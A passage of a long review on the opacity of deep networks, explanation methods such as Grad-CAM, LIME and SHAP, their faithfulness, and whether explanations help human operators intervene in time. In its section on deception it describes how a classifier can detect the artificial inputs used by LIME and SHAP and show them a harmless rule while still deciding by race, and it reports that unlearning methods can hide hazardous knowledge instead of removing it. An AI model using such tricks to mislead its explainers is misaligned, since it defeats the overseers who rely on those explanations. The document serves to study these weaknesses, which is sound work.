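# Opacity of deep neural networks in safety-critical decisions: do explanations let operators intervene in time?

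## What does a deep network hide, and what must an operator do to stop it in time?

Deep neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use them to look for bleeding on brain scans, carmakers use them to recognise pedestrians, and factories use them to find faulty parts. The networks make mistakes, so a person usually stands by to catch them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this oversight for high-risk systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the Act says that person must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the outputs, and override or disregard them.

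An operator is whoever is responsible for accepting, overriding or stopping the system's decision, such as a radiologist, driver, inspector or controller. Operators cannot look into a network and see why it gave a particular answer, so engineers have built tools that attach an explanation to the answer to help operators know when to step in. Whether this works depends on what remains hidden in the network and how long the operator has to act.

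### From a scan to a score

A brain scan enters the network as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative sum with zero. It does this many times over with different weights, and the results form a new list. (Each unit that computes one such sum is a "neuron".) The next layer treats the new list in the same way. In symbols, layer $k$ computes

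$$h_k = f(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)$$

where $h_{k-1}$ is the incoming list, $W_k$ a table of weights, $b_k$ a list of constants, and $f$ the step that removes negative numbers. Without $f$ the whole stack would collapse into a single multiplication. After perhaps dozens of layers the last one yields one number, say 0.93, which the software displays as the probability of a bleed.

Training sets the weights without anyone choosing them. It starts with random values, compares the network's outputs with the correct answers for thousands of scans, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

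Anyone with the network's file can read all the weights, and each step from scan to score is ordinary arithmetic. But a weight of −0.017 can't be interpreted by itself, because its effect depends on the numbers that arrive from the layer before and on what every later layer does with the result, and both change from scan to scan. A radiologist would give a reason such as "a bright crescent under the skull", but no entry in the file is labeled with a reason like that.

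A deep network is opaque when a person cannot work out from its parameters (its weights and constants) why it gave an output or when it will fail. *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, separates three sources of opacity that call for different remedies. The first is secrecy, which a regulator could end by ordering a company to disclose its model. The second is lack of training, since many people have never learned to read code and weights, and teaching helps. The third is scale. Even an expert with full access to the model cannot follow it, because too many parts interact in ways that do not match the steps of human reasoning. A hospital that buys software to read scans may well face all three, but explanation tools mainly address scale.

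Researchers disagree about how severe the opacity of scale is. In 2023 a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. The project's founder, Cammarata, has since become much more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model, have one main job, and that only 2–4% still resist understanding. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one job. Meanwhile, two leading AI companies have adopted less ambitious goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes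 a similar shift at Anthropic, from seeking a full account of a network's mechanisms to safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months.

This dispute makes only a limited difference to an operator. Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron responds to does not show a radiologist how thousands of them combined to process the scan on the screen. Cammarata's findings also took many months of study, far longer than the minutes a radiologist has.

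### Four steps and a deadline

An operator intervenes when they override, correct or stop the system before harm occurs. To do so, they must notice that something is wrong, judge whether the system or their own view is right, choose an action, and carry it out. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the work almost identically, into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In their example, a radiologist spots a false positive, concludes that it endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report.

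Any of these steps can fail. To notice an error, the operator needs an available cue, and must pick it out from everything else on the display and read it correctly. To act, as Gaube and colleagues point out, the operator needs authority, skill and willingness, as well as an action that still works at that moment. For example, a radiologist who sees the error but has no permission to change the report cannot intervene.

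Opacity causes the most harm at the judging step, when the operator must decide whether the network is wrong. It is often easy to notice a disagreement, such as when the tool marks a bleed and the radiologist sees none, but the disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. The radiologist may have missed a thin bleed, which is presumably the kind of error the hospital bought the tool to catch. An explanation could help most here. If it showed that the alarm was based on the glare around a metal clip, the radiologist could dismiss the alarm with some confidence.

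All of this has to happen before a deadline. Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017), in *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)*, account for such deadlines in a method for estimating how often control-room crews at American nuclear plants will fail at a task. In an accident, the time available runs from when the first cue reaches the crew to when action no longer helps. The time required is how long the crew needs to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and carry out the action. If the time required exceeds the time available, the analyst sets the probability of failure to 1.

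With the four steps written out separately, the condition is

$$t_{notice} + t_{judge} + t_{choose} + t_{act} \le B$$

where $B$ is the time budget: the time between the first sign of a failure and the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent harm. A late sign shrinks the budget even when the accident itself unfolds no faster. If there is no sign at all, Xing and colleagues assume that operators will not respond. An explanation belongs on the left-hand side, because reading it adds to the time for judging. It may repay those seconds by settling the question sooner. If it doesn't, it can improve the operator's judgement and still make the intervention too late.

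The times also vary between people and occasions, so the condition can hold on average and still fail quite often. Xing and colleagues therefore treat both times as probability distributions. They write the probability of human error as $P_t + P_c$, where $P_t$ is the chance that the time available is shorter than the time required, and $P_c$ covers every other way in which the crew can fail. Suppose operators need 8 seconds on average and the situation allows 10, with standard deviations of 2 seconds and 1 second. The average margin is 2 seconds, but if the two times are independent and normally distributed, the margin has a standard deviation of about 2.2 seconds and falls below zero in nearly one attempt in five. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) criticizes nuclear practice because analysts typically use a single figure for the time required, which can mask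 differences among crews and plant conditions. Such estimates also tend to be too low, according to Xing and colleagues, who advise analysts to ask how long the slowest crews would take.

The method assumes trained crews with written procedures. A driver whose car has just misread the road has no procedure or colleagues to consult, so the nuclear timings do not apply to driving, although the inequality still does.

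### Explaining, predicting and controlling

People who ask for explanations often also want to know when the system will fail, or to be able to change what it does. Explanation, prediction and control are separate abilities, and the scan reader can illustrate all three.

Suppose a heatmap, a picture that colours the parts of the scan that counted most, correctly shows that the metal clip caused today's false alarm. The radiologist can now explain this output but still can't predict which of tomorrow's scans will go wrong, since the tool may read most scans with clips correctly. The radiologist also can't stop a false alarm if the software sends every alarm straight to the surgeon on call. If the hospital's records show that the tool misses far more bleeds on images from one old scanner, the staff can predict failures without knowing the cause. The hospital can also control the tool by switching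 it off, even if nobody knows why it erred or when it will err again.

Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human control redressed* that a person could forecast a system's performance from its past accuracy without understanding how it reaches any particular result. In their experiment, 119 students played a spaceship-landing video game, then watched the first half to three quarters of recorded landings and guessed how each would end. The students were told who was flying. They correctly predicted 66% of the failures when the pilot was human and 54% when it was a neural network, where chance would give 50%. The network had learned an odd technique of touching down outside the target and sliding into it. The students didn't realise that they were worse at predicting the network, which is arguably the more worrying result, because people who think they can see failures coming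 have little reason to ask for help. However, the experiment used only one game, and the students got no feedback on their guesses.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, much like the one above, but adds that an automatic limit or a precautionary shutdown can act on a warning signal before anyone understands the problem. Such a rule removes most of the judging time from the inequality, but it will sometimes stop a system that was working properly.

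The three abilities can support one another. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out neurons in language models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. Understanding some of the parts in this way let them steer the models' behaviour about as well as purpose-trained methods do. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so inspection can expose a control that only seems to work. But they studied models outside live operation, with no deadline. An operator with a few seconds needs a warning and a working control first, and an explanation is useful to the extent that it helps the operator decide whether to use that control.

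### Approving, supervising and reviewing

The time an operator has to intervene depends heavily on the role the organisation has given them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for these roles. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors a running system and handles exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

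Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare approving to a gate and supervising to a switch. When a person must approve each decision, nothing happens without them. A supervised system carries on by default, and the person can only redirect it. The two can look very similar on a screen, where one program acts only if the operator approves and another acts unless the operator vetoes within a short time. If the operator is distracted during that time, the second program acts but the first does not.

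When the system waits for an operator's approval, the operator usually has minutes to decide, depending on how urgent the case is. A patient with a bleed cannot wait long, and neither can the patients behind them in the queue. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, approval turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases to get through.

A supervisor has minutes to intervene in some industrial processes but only seconds on the road, as did the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Supervisors also have to stay alert through long stretches when nothing goes wrong, and their vigilance fades. Some actions are too fast for any supervisor to correct. Baum and Laux cite automatic emergency braking, where a person may be able to adjust the trigger distance beforehand but cannot correct the system in the moment.

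Reviewing happens over days or weeks. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. A reviewer has time for a long explanation that would be useless to a driver. But the output has normally taken effect by then, and the reviewer can prevent only later harm, perhaps by having engineers retrain the model or by restricting it to certain patients. Baum and Laux's test is whether the person can act before the output takes effect, however much time has passed, so a clerk who checks a week's decisions before anyone sends them out can still intervene in every one.

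Organisations can combine the arrangements. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who corrects a single report on the spot and passes the pattern of errors on to the people who maintain the system. The two tasks allow very different amounts of time, and an explanation that suits one may not suit the other.

### Two ways to rely on a model wrongly

Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, as when a radiologist sends home a patient with a bleed that the tool missed. Underreliance means rejecting the system when it is right, such as by dismissing a bleed that the tool found. Both can do harm. Gaube and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" to mean intervening on erroneous outputs while trusting sound ones.

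A total score cannot show whether an operator manages this. For example, a tool might label 100 scans "bleed" or "no bleed" and get 90 right. Without explanations, radiologists might accept 72 of the 90 right answers and reject 5 of the 10 wrong ones, making 77 correct decisions. If explanations led them to trust the tool more, whether it was right or wrong, they might accept 81 of the right answers and reject only 3 of the wrong ones, making 84 correct decisions. The explanations would look like a success if judged only by the total, although the radiologists would catch fewer of the tool's mistakes.

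## How are explanations of a deep network made, and do they describe it truthfully?

An explanation unrelated to what a network computed can't reliably show a radiologist when to reject the network's answer. Most explanations in use are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after training without changing the network. A few applications instead use models simple enough to read directly. The most common type of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. For an image, software displays the scores as a heatmap.

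Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, and it is easy to confuse with plausibility. For the false alarm caused by the metal clip, a faithful heatmap would mark the clip. A heatmap that marked a suspicious shadow instead would be false, even though it might look more convincing to the radiologist.

### Heatmaps from gradients

The simplest heatmap uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For pixel $x_i$ the software computes $\partial S/\partial x_i$, where $S$ is the network's score for "bleed". If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, its gradient is about 0.2. One backward pass through the layers gives the gradients of all the pixels.

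Gradients describe only tiny changes, which causes a problem called saturation. When the evidence for a bleed is overwhelming, darkening it slightly barely lowers the score, so the bleed can get a gradient near zero although it is the reason for the alarm. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often all black, and moving in small steps to the real scan, adding up the gradients on the way:

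$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The resulting scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the scan and its output for the baseline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two other variants. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the layers, which gives a sharper heatmap.

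Grad-CAM works with larger regions. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, each recording where in the image some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the score with respect to every cell, averages it over each grid $F_k$ to get a weight $a_k$, and combines the grids as

$$\max\Big(0, \sum_k a_k F_k\Big)$$

The software then stretches the result to the size of the scan. If the grid has 7 × 7 cells and the image 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, so the map cannot outline a thin bleed. Grad-CAM is still widely used in medicine. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found that 31 of the 47 studies that gave explanations used it.

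### LIME's local linear fit

LIME needs no access to the network's layers. It creates many variations of one input, for example by hiding patches of a scan or adding noise to a patient's laboratory values, and records the model's output for each. Then it fits a simple linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to variations that are close to the original. In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, it looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

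$$\sum_{x'} [f(x') - g(x')]^2\,\pi_x(x') + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model, $x'$ a variation, $\pi_x(x')$ its closeness to the original input $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ a penalty on the number of features the formula uses. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

A straight line can fit a model's output badly. For example, a model might raise an alarm when blood pressure is very low or very high, while the patient's pressure is in the middle. The best line through the surrounding cases is flat, so blood pressure gets a coefficient near zero, although a large change in either direction would set off the alarm. Using a smaller neighbourhood won't help, because the model's output is also flat close to the patient.

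### Shapley values

SHAP, the other widely used method of this kind, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the model's output is the payout. As *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) puts it, a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution across all possible orderings of the features. For feature $i$ out of $n$,

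$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. SHAP fills in the absent features with values from background data.

An alarm model might look for two warning signs, A and B. It scores 0.1 when neither is present, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both. If A comes first, it adds 0.2 and B then adds 0.6. If B comes first, it adds 0.1 and A then adds 0.7. The Shapley value of each sign is its average contribution over the two orders, which is (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45 for A and (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 for B. The two values sum to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

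Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Twenty features have about a million, and thirty have more than a billion. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) notes that exact computation is generally considered intractable, so SHAP approximates the values. There are efficient exact methods for some models, such as ensembles of decision trees. For others, software can try a random sample of the combinations or treat whole patches of an image as single features. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) assumes that only small groups of features interact. If they interact only in pairs, twenty features require 210 numbers rather than about a million.

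### Two alarms with the same explanation

Even an exact calculation discards information. The alarm above responds mainly to the combination of signs, whereas an additive alarm could follow the formula 0.1 + 0.45A + 0.35B, where A and B are each 1 if its sign is present and 0 if not.

| Signs present | Combination alarm | Additive alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.3 | 0.55 |
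| B only | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When both signs are present, the two alarms give the same score and have the same Shapley values, 0.45 and 0.35. Suppose each alarm sounds when its score is above 0.5, and the operator discovers that sign B came from a faulty sensor. Without B, the combination alarm's score drops to 0.3 and it stops sounding, while the additive alarm's score drops only to 0.55 and it keeps sounding. The operator needs to know which alarm is in use but can't tell from the Shapley values.

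Measuring the interaction between the signs does distinguish the combination alarm from the additive one. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the interaction of two features in a two-feature model as the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. The result is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 for the combination alarm and 0.9 − 0.55 − 0.45 + 0.1 = 0 for the additive one. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) lists many methods for measuring interactions and a software library, shapiq, that computes them for any model. These methods give the operator more to read, since twenty features form 190 pairs.

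Shapley values can also rank features incorrectly. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction can score higher than a relevant one. A feature is irrelevant here if it belongs to no minimal set of features that determines the prediction.

### Changed inputs and similar cases

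A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, usually the smallest one the software can find. The statement "Without sign B, the alarm would not have sounded" is true of the combination alarm and false of the additive one, so it gives the operator with the faulty sensor the information the Shapley values left out. But removing A silences both alarms, so software that displayed only that counterfactual would again make them look alike.

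Counterfactuals are harder to produce for images. Changing many pixels by amounts too small to see can flip a network's answer, but a radiologist learns nothing from two scans that look the same. Developers therefore restrict the search to realistic images, often with a second network that generates them, and that network can also make mistakes.

Other tools show similar cases from the training data. The software takes the list of numbers that a late layer computed for the current scan, finds the training scans with the closest lists, and displays those scans with their confirmed diagnoses. A radiologist can judge whether the cases are alike, and may well become suspicious if all the matches come from one old scanner. However, two scans can have close lists for many reasons, and the display doesn't show which of those reasons affected the score.

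### Scrambling the network

Researchers have no verified account of what a deep network computed against which to check an explanation, so they test faithfulness indirectly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that they use several tests that are not equivalent. One test removes the features with the highest attribution scores and measures how far the output falls. Another checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output from a baseline. Integrated Gradients passes this second test automatically, even if its scores are wrong in other ways.

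Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check in 2018. They took image networks, including one trained on ImageNet, a collection of a million images, and replaced their weights with random values layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on the learning should change. The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation, and from a hybrid of it with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same. With Integrated Gradients, the division of pixels into those that counted for the answer and those that counted against it changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird in the photograph stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random.

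They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise meaningless answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced similar pictures to the methods that failed. A radiologist could therefore find such a heatmap convincing because it outlines the anatomy, regardless of what the network did.

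Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the methods may have failed the test because of the images chosen. If a picture has one centred object, a trained network and a random one might both respond to it, so two similar heatmaps could both be right. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew the correct heatmap. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

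Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that heatmaps of pure random noise score very well on the test although they explain nothing, because they differ from one another as much as possible. Plain gradients resemble noise, which may be part of why they passed. Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of a network's behaviour in place, because parts of the image that the lower layers filter out remain irrelevant. When Binder and colleagues covered regions of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, reversing the earlier ranking.

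Neither reply disputes that a heatmap should depend on the model. Together they show that failing on one set of images is not enough to reject a method, and that passing is weak evidence for it. Buyers of such software also have no agreed ranking of methods, because the ranking depends on the test.

### Deception and disagreement

LIME and SHAP both rely on artificial inputs, and Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built a classifier that used only race to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. They then added a second program that detected artificial inputs and applied a harmless rule to them. LIME and SHAP therefore based their explanations mostly on the harmless rule, while real defendants still got predictions based on race.

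When the harmless rule used one decoy feature, LIME ranked the decoy first for every defendant tested. The attack on SHAP displaced race from first place in 84% of cases with one decoy and 67% with two. SHAP was harder to fool because its scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread them over several features. The classifier built to deceive SHAP also did not fully match the original, agreeing with it on 91% of the Florida cases and only 75% of cases in a data set about crime in American communities. Defences have followed, such as *SHLIME* (2025).

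This weakness matters even if a hospital's supplier isn't trying to deceive anyone, as is probably the case. LIME and SHAP build their explanations from a model's outputs on altered inputs, such as scans with half their patches blanked out. The model was never trained on such scans, so its outputs for them may have little to do with how it processes real ones.

Different methods also give different explanations of the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often encountered such disagreements. They then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels.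 LIME and SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a Shapley value an average over many large ones, so both can be correct and still differ. An operator who sees conflicting explanations still has to choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues asked users of these tools how they resolved disagreements, 86% of the answers described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or showed that the user did not know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks so that the methods agree more often. Operators would then face this choice less often, but the methods can agree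 and still be wrong.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared heatmaps with radiologists' judgement. Two radiologists outlined ten types of finding on chest X-rays, and these outlines served as the correct answer. The researchers scored seven heatmap methods and a separate group of radiologists against them, using overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together, and hit rate is how often the single most important point falls inside the correct outline.

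Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 27% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29% worse. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76% worse, and it tended to grow when a finding was small or had a complicated shape. Grad-CAM's overlap was better than the radiologists' on two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), where it was 56% better. Its heatmaps tended to be less accurate when the network was less confident, which is when a radiologist would have the most reason to consult them.

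Later results on other kinds of scan look better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that, on 912 images, Grad-CAM had an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines of tumours and a hit rate of 0.91. The few lesions it missed were mostly under 3 millimetres wide or low in contrast. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* reports a similar overlap of 0.71 for heart MRI scans. By contrast, Saporta and colleagues measured an overlap of only 0.16 for tubes, pacemakers and other devices on chest X-rays, although their network was excellent at detecting them.

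A low overlap doesn't prove that a heatmap is unfaithful. If the network recognised a pacemaker from its wires, a faithful heatmap would mark the wires and score badly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the network or the heatmap caused the low overlap. High overlap is also ambiguous, because a method that always highlights dense tissue would score well on tumours without describing the network.

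### An impossibility theorem

The two alarms are an instance of a general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how a model would respond if one feature changed within a certain range around the current case, for example whether the output would rise or fall, or change at all. They prove that some of the most popular attribution methods cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing.

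The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over a set of baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take a continuous range of values around the case, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. The theorem as stated does not cover the alarms' signs, which are only present or absent, but the proof extends to features with more than a few possible values. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to show the behavior the user is asking about near the case while following straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately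 sized networks that replace negative sums with zero satisfy this.

Suppose the user applies any decision rule that depends only on the attribution. Let the specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the starting hypothesis, say "the output does not respond to this feature", and the sensitivity the probability of correctly rejecting it, each taken for the worst model that fits. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

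A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so the attribution has guaranteed nothing.

The proof keeps the model's behaviour fixed near the case and changes it far away, where the baseline cases lie. Because the attribution depends on the baseline, these distant changes can move a feature's score to any value. A feature can therefore get the same score in two models even if, near the case, one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls.

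Explanation methods could still work better on trained networks than they do in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image data sets, training ten networks on each. They used each method's explanations to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the network's output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

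Despite the theorem, most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly, and plain gradients reliably show the effect of a small enough change. The user can also skip attribution and run the model on changed inputs. Checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs for over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. The operator with the faulty sensor needs only one run, with B removed. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define their question first and then choose a method that answers it.

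*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a computer-checked theorem about ranking correlated features by importance. If heart rate and breathing rate nearly always rise together, equally accurate models may rely mostly on one or mostly on the other. When they do, no complete ranking of the two can stay the same across these models and be faithful to each of them. After a hospital retrains its tool, the explanations could therefore change even though the tool's accuracy does not.

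### Is an approximation good enough?

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that these explanations are approximations but argue that they are still useful. They are replying to critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. Hatherley and colleagues answer that we rely on human experts' explanations even though experts often cannot describe how they really reached a judgement, and that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input did.

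The appeal to science seems partly right. Rudin's argument shows that a simple explanation must leave something out, but not that it leaves out what the user needs. The Shapley values of the two alarms correctly show that A contributed more than B on average, and fail only when the operator asks what would happen without B. The comparison with human experts is weaker, because a radiologist can ask a colleague a follow-up question but not a heatmap. Hatherley and colleagues do not consider post-hoc explanations a complete solution, and recommend adding information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses.

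### Newer attributions and internal features

Attribution methods have continued to improve. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) introduces VTRACE, a method for models that answer questions about images. The evaluation adds parts of the input in order of their scores and measures how quickly the model's support for its answer returns. It also removes them in that order and measures how quickly the support falls. On one benchmark, VTRACE scored 0.603 for adding, where higher is better, against 0.560 for the best of seven earlier methods. When the model's answers were wrong, it still led by 0.591 to 0.572. This is encouraging for operators, who most need a faithful explanation when the model is wrong, but the lead is modest and the test again relies on artificially altered inputs.

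Other researchers look for explanations inside the network. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as an engine or a rib, so that an explanation could name what the network detected as well as where. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found that ten such features per image preserved 87.8% of a medical network's performance on later tasks. But *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, in a network that recognises aircraft, some features had several unrelated meanings and the information behind a prediction was often spread over many features. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*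 (2025) instead makes a network's neurons searchable by concept, so an engineer could look for neurons that respond to metal clips.

Researchers have also applied the randomised-weights test to these methods. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that the features sparse autoencoders extracted from language models with random weights scored about as well on a standard measure of interpretability as those from trained models. *SAEBench* (2025) also found only a slight difference on that measure, but trained models did significantly better on most tests that compared features with known labels. The features therefore seem to reflect some of what a network has learned, but the fact that a feature is easy to describe is poor evidence that it does so.

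Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial data whose true features they knew, and three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of those features. On real networks, autoencoders with partly random components scored almost as high as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and just as high on editing the network's behaviour (0.73 versus 0.72).

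One way to combine attribution with internal features is to give each feature a SHAP score. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested such scores for 116 features by changing each feature's strength and measuring the effect. The scores correlated moderately with the size of a feature's effect, at about 0.26 to 0.28, but did not show its direction. An operator would have some idea of which features were involved, but could not tell whether a feature had raised or lowered the output.

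## Do explanations improve human decisions on average?

How faithfully a heatmap describes a network might not determine whether it helps a radiologist. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a task and a model's predictions, show explanations to only some of them, and compare how often each group decides correctly. There are now enough of these experiments to pool the results.

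### The right comparison group

People who see a model's prediction with an explanation usually make better decisions than people who work without help, but the prediction alone might account for the improvement. A fair test of explanations therefore needs a group with AI-only support, which sees the prediction without an explanation.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested all three groups. Participants predicted people's incomes from census data, or whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each explanation was a short rule listing the facts about the person that were enough to settle the model's prediction, whatever the other facts were. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list the average accuracy of each group:

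| Task | No help | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Reoffending | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% |

On the income task, people who saw only the prediction scored six points higher than people who had no help, and people who also saw an explanation scored nine points higher. With 50 people in each group, the extra three points could easily be luck. On the reoffending task, the people who saw explanations did worst.

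### How to read a pooled effect

Three points of accuracy may be a lot on one task and little on another. Researchers who pool experiments therefore convert each result to a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explained}} - \bar{x}_{\text{prediction only}}}{s}$$

On the income task, the standard deviation $s$ was 10.6 points, so $d$ = 3/10.6 = 0.28. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The figures below are Hedges' $g$, which is $d$ corrected for small samples.

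The pooled effect is a weighted average of the results $g_i$ of all the experiments:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the variance in experiment $i$'s estimate due to its limited sample size, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effect across experiments. Larger experiments get more weight, but $\tau^2$ limits their advantage. In Schemmer and colleagues' analysis, an experiment with about 150 people in each group got 15.7% of the weight, and one in which only 15 people saw explanations still got 4.9%.

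The 95% interval around a pooled effect describes how precisely researchers know the average. It can be narrow even if explanations help a lot on some tasks and do harm on others.

### Haag's meta-analysis

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, three times as many articles as Schemmer and colleagues had. Every study measured the share of correct decisions on tasks with right and wrong answers. Each compared separate groups of people, because someone who does a task first without explanations and then with them may improve simply through practice.

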